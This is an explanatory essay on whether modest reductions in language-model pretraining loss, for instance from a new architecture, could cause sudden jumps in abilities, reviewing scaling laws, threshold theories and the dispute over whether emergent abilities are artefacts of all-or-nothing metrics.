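# Small improvements in pretraining loss and sudden jumps in AI capability

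## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run an enormous amount of text and code through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. Pretraining loss is the average error in those predictions. Developers have reduced it for years by using larger networks, more text and more computing power ("compute"), and occasionally a new architecture, meaning a new design for the network. A new architecture usually reduces loss modestly and smoothly. But some researchers suspect that certain abilities appear only once loss falls below a particular level, in which case a modest reduction could abruptly change what a model can do. The worry is greatest for dangerous abilities, such as breaking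 into computer networks, because developers and governments would have little time to prepare.

### Loss and perplexity

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the probability for "chocolate" is the one the model gave it after "I really like". A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum being averaged, one given 0.25 adds 1.39, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61.

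These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and 1.39 nats equal 2 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a good coding scheme can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the loss in bits is the average number of bits per token in a text compressed using the model. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

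Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 nats gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Log-perplexity, the quantity on OpenAI's charts, is therefore the same as the loss.

A loss figure means little without the text it was measured on and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, warn that losses from different bodies of training text are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty for comparisons between companies. Tokenizers also affect the comparison. For example, if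 one model has a loss of 1.6 nats per token on tokens that average four bytes, and another has 1.8 nats on tokens that average five, the second has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte (0.52 bits against 0.58). *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the company Magic's account of its own training methods, uses bits per byte, which corrects for differences between tokenizers but not for differences in the text.

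The loss is also an average over tokens, so a fall of 0.01 nats can come from a tiny improvement on every token or from an improvement of a full nat on one token in a hundred. In the second case, the model now gives the right token 2.7 times its previous probability at those positions. If those tokens are the digits in worked sums, the two cases will produce very different scores on an arithmetic test.

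### Scaling laws and architecture

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. It could not reliably predict the next digit of a stranger's telephone number, or every word choice in ordinary prose. The loss that would remain is the irreducible loss, and everything above it is reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data, its average unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The paper also cautions against concluding from a flattening loss curve that nothing useful remains to learn, since the last few bits may carry a good deal of meaning.

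A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of model size, data or compute. For compute it has the form

L = L_inf + a / C^g

where L is the loss, L_inf the irreducible loss, C the compute that goes into training, and a and g positive constants that researchers obtain by fitting the formula to a series of training runs. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent g sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks as compute grows. Other versions treat model size and data separately, each with its own term and exponent. Developers rely on such fits for planning: according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI used this form to forecast the loss of GPT-4 from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

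Henighan and colleagues list a small exponent for language, 0.048. Their fit has no separate L_inf because they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language, even with the largest models of the time. With g rounded to 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 3.4 percent, ten times the compute cuts it by 11 percent, and halving that loss would take about a million times the compute. So a reduction that looks trivial on a chart can require a very large amount of extra compute.

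An architecture is the design of the network, as distinct from its size, training data and training recipe. The LSTM is an architecture that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. In the transformer, which underlies most large language models today, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. State-space models are a more recent family of architectures that, like the LSTM, compress the past into a running summary, but in a form that suits modern chips better.

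In the formula, L_inf belongs to the text, and in principle no architecture can lower it (although a fitted value may absorb some of a design's weaknesses). What a better design can do is lower a, which has the same effect as multiplying the compute:

L = L_inf + a / (kC)^g

Here k is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old design would need to match the new one. With g = 0.05, an architecture worth a doubling of compute lowers reducible loss by the same 3.4 percent. A better design might also raise the exponent g. This would matter more, because k would then grow with scale and small experiments would understate it. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a modified transformer, cites work suggesting that most proposed techniques change the curve's offset but not its exponent. The theory in *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does allow architecture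 to change the exponent, because it treats the exponent for model size as the product of a factor that depends on the data and a factor that measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. Researchers measure the size of architectural gains in practice with ablation studies, in which they change one component and train again.

### Tasks, metrics and thresholds

A downstream task is any test of ability other than the next-token prediction used in pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) discusses many, including three-digit addition, unscrambling words, and exam questions in law and history. In most of its examples, the model receives no training on the task, only a prompt with a few solved cases.

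Pretraining loss and task performance are loosely linked. Du and colleagues write the probability of a correct answer to a question as exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on that answer. They stress that ℓ is not the pretraining loss, which averages over every token of every document. Pretraining loss can fall while ℓ for a given question stays the same.

Much then depends on how one scores the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines the two most common all-or-nothing metrics. Exact string match is 1 if the output matches the target in every character and 0 otherwise. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A continuous metric changes whenever the model's probabilities change. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the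 model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options and gives the correct one a probability of 0.24, one wrong option 0.28, and the other two 0.24 each. Its multiple choice grade is 0 and its Brier score is 0.77. A slightly better model gives the correct option 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. This shift of four percentage points raises the grade to 1 and lowers the Brier score to 0.69.

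Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that the scale at which it appears is not fixed, since better data, for instance, may bring it on sooner. Du and colleagues move the definition onto the loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Whether the suddenness is real or a product of all-or-nothing scoring remains in dispute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records. The loss-based definition comes with a formula. If zero stands for the performance of random guessing, then

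performance = 0 when L is at or above η, and f(L) when L is below η

where η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss falls. The formula does not fix how steeply f rises. A task on which performance leaves the level of chance at η and then creeps upward has a threshold in this sense, but not one that would alarm anybody.

### The five premises

The argument that a new architecture could bring a sudden and dangerous gain in ability runs as follows.

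1. A new architecture lowers loss by more than ordinary scaling would in the same period.
2. Lower loss brings the same abilities whatever the means of lowering it.
3. Some abilities have a sharp threshold in loss.
4. One release can carry a model across that threshold.
5. Some of those abilities are dangerous.

Premise 1 compares a new design with the progress the developer would have made anyway. If a company triples its compute every year, an architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of three gives it one year of ordinary progress early. Ablation studies are the most direct evidence on this, but researchers usually run them on models far smaller than the leading ones. The loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 covers full-size models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, but it doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size, data and training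 recipe.

Wei and colleagues drew their examples from transformers, and so did Du and colleagues, who name fundamentally different architectures as a gap in their study. Applying a threshold found in transformers to a new design depends on Premise 2. The premise can be tested by training two designs to the same loss on the same text and comparing them on downstream tasks. If it is false, a new design might reach an ability at a higher loss than transformers do, and a warning level taken from transformers would then come too late. Pachocki's proposal to build safety standards on perplexity would have the same problem.

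Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 3. Theory shows whether a smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in success. Comparisons of released models show whether steep rises occur in practice, but these models differ in many ways, so the cause is hard to identify. Controlled training runs are a better test than these comparisons because they use the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and researchers can score the results with both continuous and all-or-nothing metrics.

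Premise 4 depends on the size of the step and the distance to the nearest threshold. Published loss curves give a fair idea of the step size, but not of the distance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Without such predictions, a developer cannot say beforehand whether the next release will cross an important threshold.

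As for premise 5, many of the abilities Wei and colleagues list, such as Persian question-answering, are harmless even if they appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues, though sceptical of emergence, explain that it worries people who work on AI safety because larger models might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. The relevant evidence comes from safety evaluations, which test models for such skills directly, and it has to show a steep rise as well as a high score.

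### Thresholds and jumps

A threshold is a level of loss above which a model does no better than chance on a task and below which it improves. A jump is a gain over time, from one model to the next, that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Discussions of emergence often conflate the two, but the argument above depends on both.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that every model with a loss of 1.50 nats or more fails a certain hacking test, and that the success rate climbs steadily to 90 percent as the loss falls to 1.45. If a company releases a model every three months, each with a loss 0.005 nats lower than the last, its models take ten releases, or two and a half years, to reach 90 percent. The first rise, to 9 percent, may be a surprise, but after that anyone who runs the test can see the trend. If a new architecture instead takes the company from 1.50 to 1.45 in a single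 release, the loss falls by little more than 3 percent, but the success rate rises from zero to 90 percent in that one release.

The same architecture brings a much smaller gain on a task without a threshold. If success on that task has always risen by one point for every 0.01 nats of improvement in loss, the new model gains five points. That makes it a good release, but it doesn't make anything possible that wasn't before.

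*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, plots the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates. On such a chart, a threshold would be a horizontal line. How sudden the change looked would depend on how fast the models' loss fell past that line and how often anyone checked. Loss falls gradually within a single training run, so a developer that tests saved copies of the model along the way may watch an ability grow over days or weeks, while the public sees it appear all at once.

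Not every jump in capability is evidence of a threshold in pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions, and then connect it to software that lets it use tools. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, the later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Both later steps can raise ability sharply without changing the pretraining loss. A sudden gain in a released product could come from any of the three, and a record of benchmark scores by date doesn't show which.

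## Theory: how a smooth fall in loss can produce a sharp rise in success

Scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly, but premise 3 holds only if success on some tasks rises steeply. Simple arithmetic shows that both can happen. It also limits how steep the rise can be, and the limit is tight when the rise is explained by the length of the answer, which is the best-known explanation.

### Long answers

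Suppose that a task takes k steps, that every step has to be right, and that the model's loss on each step is l nats. (The letter k stood for the compute-equivalent gain above; from here on it counts steps.) A loss of l means that the model gives the right step a probability of exp(−l), so its chance of getting all k steps right is

success ≈ exp(−l)^k = exp(−k l)

Schaeffer and colleagues use this argument, with tokens as the steps, to explain how exact string match can make a smooth improvement look like a sudden new ability. With k = 100, a loss of 0.05 nats per step gives a success rate of 0.7 percent, 0.03 gives 5 percent, and 0.01 gives 37 percent. At 0.7 percent, a model would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about half the time, and the ability would seem absent.

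Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the steps are not independent. The formula is still exact for one particular answer to one question, because a model's probability of writing a whole string is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. But it can be wrong when it uses the average loss over many questions. If half the questions in a test have a total loss (k times l) of 0.1 and the other half 9.9, the average is 5 and the formula predicts a success rate of 0.7 percent. The true rate is 45 percent, because the model gets most of the easy half right.

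Some measurements fit the exponential form. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites a 2021 machine translation study by Gordon and colleagues in which BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, fell roughly exponentially as the loss rose. Three-digit addition, a standard example of emergence, is also consistent with it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, quotes success rates of 1, 8 and 80 percent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Under the formula, these rates correspond to total losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats per answer. A smooth power law in parameter count, fitted to the first and last losses, predicts 10 percent success for the middle model, close to the actual 8 percent. Three points are weak evidence, but they can be explained without an abrupt change between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

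Success reaches 10 percent when k l is 2.30 and 90 percent when k l is 0.105, so the loss per step, l, must fall by a factor of about 22 between the two, whatever the number of steps, k. On a task of 100 steps it must fall from 0.023 to 0.001, and on a task of 1,000 steps from 0.0023 to 0.0001. A longer task therefore moves the threshold to a lower loss but doesn't make it sharper in relative terms. By the same formula, a new architecture that cuts the loss per step by 5 percent can add at most about 2 percentage points to the success rate on a task of any length.

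If the loss per step fell only as fast as the average loss, climbing from 10 to 90 percent success would be infeasible, because the required 22-fold fall would take about 10^27 times the compute at a scaling exponent of 0.05. Yet in the addition example, the total loss fell 21-fold with only 29 times as many parameters. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of open transformers. At that rate, 29 times the parameters lowers the average loss by only about a quarter. The loss on addition therefore fell far faster than the average, and the length of the answer can't explain why.

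The value of k depends on more than the number of tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov and Dong, 2025) estimates that 5 to 10 percent of tokens really depend on distant context, and argues that the rest become easier to predict as context builds up. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a 1 percent chance of error, the whole answer would be right 0.004 percent of the time. If only 50 of the tokens carried that risk, it would be right about 60 percent of the time. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines reported cases in which accuracy collapses on longer tasks, and finds that the collapse depends more on the task's structure, such as how many facts it involves, than on its length. These corrections change k but do not affect the 22-fold result.

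Errors that make later errors more likely can change the threshold. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than the exponential decline that a constant error rate would produce, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. If, for example, each step raises the error rate of the next by 5 percent, the rate after 100 steps is 131 times its starting value. If a better model reduces that increase to 4 percent, the rate is only 51 times its starting value.

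Error correction has a larger effect, and it makes the threshold sharper. If a perfect checker inspects the 100 steps in ten blocks of ten, with up to three tries per block, each try at a block fails with probability q = 1 − exp(−10 l), and the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − q³)^10. Success is then 10 percent at a loss per step of 0.089 and 90 percent at 0.025. This is a 3.6-fold fall in loss, compared with 22-fold without error correction. With ten tries per block, a 1.9-fold fall is enough.

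A perfect checker is an idealisation, but some work has a good one, such as the tests for a program. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows more generally that a flawless verifier that periodically checks and repairs the output limits how much error can accumulate. Without an outside check, the model has to notice its own mistakes, and it may get better at this as its loss falls. Suppose its error rate per step drops from 5 to 2 percent while the share of errors it catches and repairs rises from none to 90 percent. Its success rate on 100-step tasks then rises from 0.6 to 82 percent, although it still makes 40 percent as many errors as before.

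### Combinations of skills

Most useful tasks call for several abilities at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out what a fall in loss does to such combinations, without trying to explain how a network learns them. Their starting point is the scaling law for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind described in 2022:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

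N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms roughly halve when N and D both grow tenfold. (That is a much faster fall than an exponent of 0.05 implies, because the fit behind that exponent had no separate term for the irreducible loss.)

Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings contribute to the reducible part of its loss. Their example is a sentence made famous by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt that "they" are the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators when asked who "they" are has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it reducible.

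The theory rests on three assumptions. First, each passage of text requires a fixed number of skills, K, drawn at random from a very long list. Second, multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and the model's average loss on them stays close to its reducible loss on ordinary text. Third, the scaling law continues to hold. Competence at a skill is the share of questions the model gets right on passages that need that skill. A wrong answer counts against every skill the passage needs, which makes the estimates of competence conservative.

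Arora and Goyal assume nothing about which passages the model gets wrong, so the errors could in principle all pile up on the same skills. Random mixing prevents this. Let θ be the share of passages with a mistake. At least a fraction 1 − α of skills then have an error rate of no more than βθ, provided that

H(θ) < K θ · KL(αβ ‖ α)

H(θ) measures how many ways the errors can be placed among the passages. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) measures how unlikely it is that a share α of the skills would have β times its fair share of the errors. Such a concentration almost certainly doesn't occur when it is improbable enough to outweigh the number of ways to place the errors.

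The step to combinations is short. Glue passages together in pairs, and each double passage draws on K random pairs of skills. A double passage contains a mistake about twice as often as a single one, so if the loss halves, the error rate on double passages equals the old rate on single passages, and the same inequality applies. Halving the reducible loss therefore guarantees for pairs of skills what the model previously guaranteed only for single ones, and another halving extends the guarantee to groups of four. Solving the inequality with eight skills per passage gives these minimum success rates, which hold for at least 80 percent of skills or combinations:

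| Passages with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 2% | no guarantee |
| 10% | 69% | 44% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 69% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 91% | 84% | 69% |

For groups of four, the guaranteed success rate rises from 2 to 69 percent while the loss falls fourfold. This is steep compared with the 22-fold result, but the table gives only minimum values. Actual success may start higher and rise more gradually, and Arora and Goyal think emergence is slow on most tasks.

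The theory also predicts that a model can succeed at combinations of skills it never met in training. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on ten billion tokens is good at most of them individually. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would be good at most combinations of eight. There are 10^32 such combinations, far more than its training text could contain.

The theory leaves out several things that matter for a warning about dangerous abilities. Its guarantee covers passages like those in the training text, and even there a minority of skills may go unlearned. Real text also comes in clusters, such as news or computer code, and Arora and Goyal say they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each, so a falling average does not guarantee progress in any one specialised field. The theory also assumes premise 2, because it works from the loss alone, regardless of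 how a developer lowered it. Arora and Goyal acknowledge in a footnote that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Arora and Goyal derive skills from the scaling law. Michaud and colleagues do the reverse, starting from the conjecture that a network learns in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact or a procedure for continuing a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. Some pieces help with prediction more often than others. They conjecture that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the n-th most common piece helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1 / n^(1+g).

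Once a network has learned the first n pieces, its remaining reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones and is proportional to 1 / n^g. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the reducible loss falls smoothly as a power of size, as in a scaling law.

With the exponent of 0.083 from the Pythia models, the thousandth piece helps on about one token in 22,000, and the millionth on one in 40 million. If learning a piece saves 2 nats on every token where it helps, the thousandth lowers the average loss by 0.00009 nats and the millionth by 0.00000005, which is too little to see on any loss curve. For a network that has already learned a million pieces, a fall of 0.01 nats means it has learned roughly 200,000 more, and the loss curve doesn't show which ones.

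Suppose a new architecture needs half as many parameters for each skill, so that a network of the same size can learn twice as many. At an exponent of 0.083, the reducible loss would fall by less than 6 percent, so a developer would see only a modest improvement even though the model had doubled its number of skills. The new skills would all be rarer in the training text than the old ones, so most would matter to very few people, but a skill that is rare in text can still be harmful.

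Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, hidden among 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. On any single subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped steeply once the network was large enough or had been trained on enough data, but the average loss over all 500 declined smoothly.

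The results for language were more mixed. The researchers recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about ten million tokens of text. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. This fits the hypothesis only if predicting a typical token relies on many discrete pieces. The abrupt drops may also be noise, since the team had only one training run per size and could not compare random seeds. They call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest assumption, and acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Earlier work they cite gives some independent support for discreteness, because it found that a particular attention pattern formed abruptly during training.

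If the hypothesis is even partly right, it fills a gap in the formula for long answers. A task that depends on one piece, or on a few pieces that a network learns at about the same stage, can go from failure to success while the average loss barely changes. Addition might be such a task. A task whose pieces the network learns at widely separated stages improves gradually. The same model would have tasks of both kinds while its average loss fell smoothly.

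### Repeated attempts

Everything so far concerns a single attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Someone who can retry therefore meets the threshold at a higher loss, and so with an earlier model, than someone who gets a single attempt. In the 100-step task, a single attempt reaches even odds when the loss per step is 0.007 nats, while 100 attempts reach even odds at 0.05 nats, about seven times higher.

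Retrying also sharpens the threshold. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries rises from 10 to 90 percent as the loss per step falls by less than half, from 0.069 to 0.038. The checker that inspects each block has the same effect, but here the check comes only at the end, and the model's user can do it. Retrying works for any task where success is obvious, such as opening a locked file, unless a failed attempt uses up the opportunity or alerts a defender.

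Whether the tries are independent matters as much as how many there are. A success rate of 1 percent can mean that the model has a 1 percent chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others. With 100 tries per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rises to 63 percent in the first case and stays at 1 percent in the second. Arbuzov and Dong report that errors on the tokens that matter vary from one sample to the next, which is why taking a majority vote over many answers recovers so much accuracy. This supports treating tries as independent, though a model that entirely lacks a necessary skill will fail no matter how many times it tries.

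A small test can miss an ability that a model already has. If the model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, ten attempts will all fail about nine times out of ten. A tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and a patient user may make far more.

### Why theory cannot locate the thresholds

The formulas above show that success can have a sharp threshold even when loss falls smoothly, and that checking and retrying can make the threshold much sharper than the length of a task alone would. To locate the threshold for a real task, one would need to know more than the average loss: how many consequential steps the task has, how the loss on those steps relates to the average, how reliably the model or its user can detect a mistake, and how many attempts are available. Researchers can estimate some of these for an existing model, but for a model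 that hasn't been trained yet, they would have to forecast even the loss on the task.

On some tasks, no model may be able to reach the 90 percent mark. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling, the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and proves that no model can exceed it. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic and formal proofs but lower for creative writing, where the right output depends on the reader. A threshold for near-perfect success is therefore possible mainly on tasks with checkable answers, where retrying also works best.

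Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting the order in which a model will learn skills by estimating how often each skill would help to predict the training text. To apply this to a dangerous skill, someone would first have to identify its building blocks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) observes that the theories of Arora and Goyal and of Michaud and colleagues both leave open what the building blocks are and how they combine in practice.

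## Released models compared: are sudden jumps made by the metric?

Theory shows that steep thresholds are possible, but not which real tasks have them. Researchers first looked for them in models that companies had already built, by plotting test scores against model size. Some curves stayed at chance through several sizes and then rose steeply. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether that shape comes from the models or from the metrics used to score them.

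### The first list of jumps

Wei and colleagues collected such curves from five families of transformers: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They looked for scores that were close to random up to some model size and well above random beyond it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For four of their examples, the table gives the sizes, in billions of parameters, of the largest model that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

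| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | First model clearly above chance | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 13 | 175 | 13 |
| Questions that tempt a model into falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 7.1 | 280 | 39 |
| Whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 62 | 540 | 9 |

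Except for addition, each rise falls in a wide gap where the family has no models. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, each at most 2.8 times as large as the one before, except the largest, which was 13 times as large. The MMLU score could have climbed steadily between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the plot would look the same. The largest GPT-3 took 13.6 times the training compute of the second largest. An architecture that helped as much as doubling the compute would cover about a quarter of that distance on a logarithmic scale. The plots therefore can't show whether one change of architecture could take a model from failure to success, as premise 4 requires.

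The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with the same one-directional type of design and eight times the training compute, so the task required more scale but no change of architecture.

Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tests that a large group of researchers assembled in 2022. Its creators wanted a number for how sudden a rise was, and called it "breakthroughness". As Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula,

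breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring models)

with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, take four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the breakthroughness is 85 / 10, or 8.5. Suppose the developer had also trained two models with sizes between the last two, and they had scored 40 and 65. The median step would then be 20 and the breakthroughness 4.25, although the ability would have developed exactly as before. A family that scored 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 90 would get 170. The number depends on which sizes a developer happens to train, and on how flat the flat part is, as much as on the height of the rise.

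BIG-bench's creators noticed that some of the most abrupt jumps in score disappeared when they gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues checked for the same effect on six BIG-bench tasks where the LaMDA models' scores had jumped, by calculating the loss on the correct answer. The loss was already improving in models of up to 27 billion parameters, while their scores were still close to random. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score took off. Wei and colleagues accepted that the usual scores can hide early progress, but they could not use the loss curves to predict when an ability would appear.

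### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues generalized this observation, arguing that three things can make a smoothly improving family of models seem to gain an ability suddenly: an all-or-nothing metric, a test with too few questions to detect rare successes, and too few large models to show the gradual improvement.

They tested the first two on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar late rise. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual. Using more test questions, the team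 also found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula exp(−k l) predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues had only published results for other model families, so they checked which metrics showed jumps. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics did. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-labelled list were measured with exact string match or multiple choice grade. That figure is weaker evidence without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all do, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Changing the metric on the same task is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, replacing multiple choice grade with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three tasks on which that happened.

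The team also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when scored on getting several in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps on Wei's list.

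In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. His paper is more cautious. It states that it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that the team could not access several of the relevant models because they were private.

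### Objections to the re-scoring

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that users often care about exact correctness. An answer with three of four digits correct is useless to someone who asks for a sum. Berti and colleagues make a related complaint about token edit distance. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724, it is only one token away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plots showing small models above chance use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look gentle.

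Another objection is that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues found this on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, using every metric BIG-bench provides for them. But partial credit doesn't make a metric continuous. BLEU, the translation score, compares runs of up to four words and can give zero to a short, fully correct answer. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate per token caused sharp changes in both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a similar score for summaries. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence for a threshold. The bend in the loss curves is better evidence, because loss is continuous.

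A continuous metric can also mislead by showing progress where there is none. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the correct option rose with model size, but so did that of the wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. A model that answers two-option questions by putting 99 percent on one option at random has an average loss of 2.3 nats and an average Brier score of 0.98. A model that gives each option 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50. The second model's scores are much better, but it is no more accurate. A smooth curve through models like these would not be early evidence of the ability.

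The re-scored GPT-3 plots also don't show that the ability was predictable, because their smooth curves were drawn with the largest model's results already included. They cover only four model sizes, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. A test of predictability would fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to predict the fourth. The earlier calculation for three-digit addition came close to such a test, but it interpolated between a small model and a large one, which is easier than extrapolating beyond the largest.

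*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives another kind of counterexample, a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric removes that limit. But the limit depends on depth, and two models with the same pretraining loss can have different depths. If such limits matter in practice, a new architecture that does more sequential computation could give a model a new ability without lowering the loss much, and a warning level based on loss would miss it.

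### Why smooth scores can still forecast badly

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, report a result that weakens Schaeffer's earlier remedy. They traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities behind them. A tester starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option and converts it to a probability. The tester then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, because the model also gives probability to many other continuations. The last step is to compute accuracy, which here is the same metric as multiple choice grade.

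The team ran twelve benchmarks on five families of open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute on each question. On a benchmark of difficult school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 percent of the questions. After the team divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, the continuous metric suggested as an alternative in 2023, did not restore the lost predictability.

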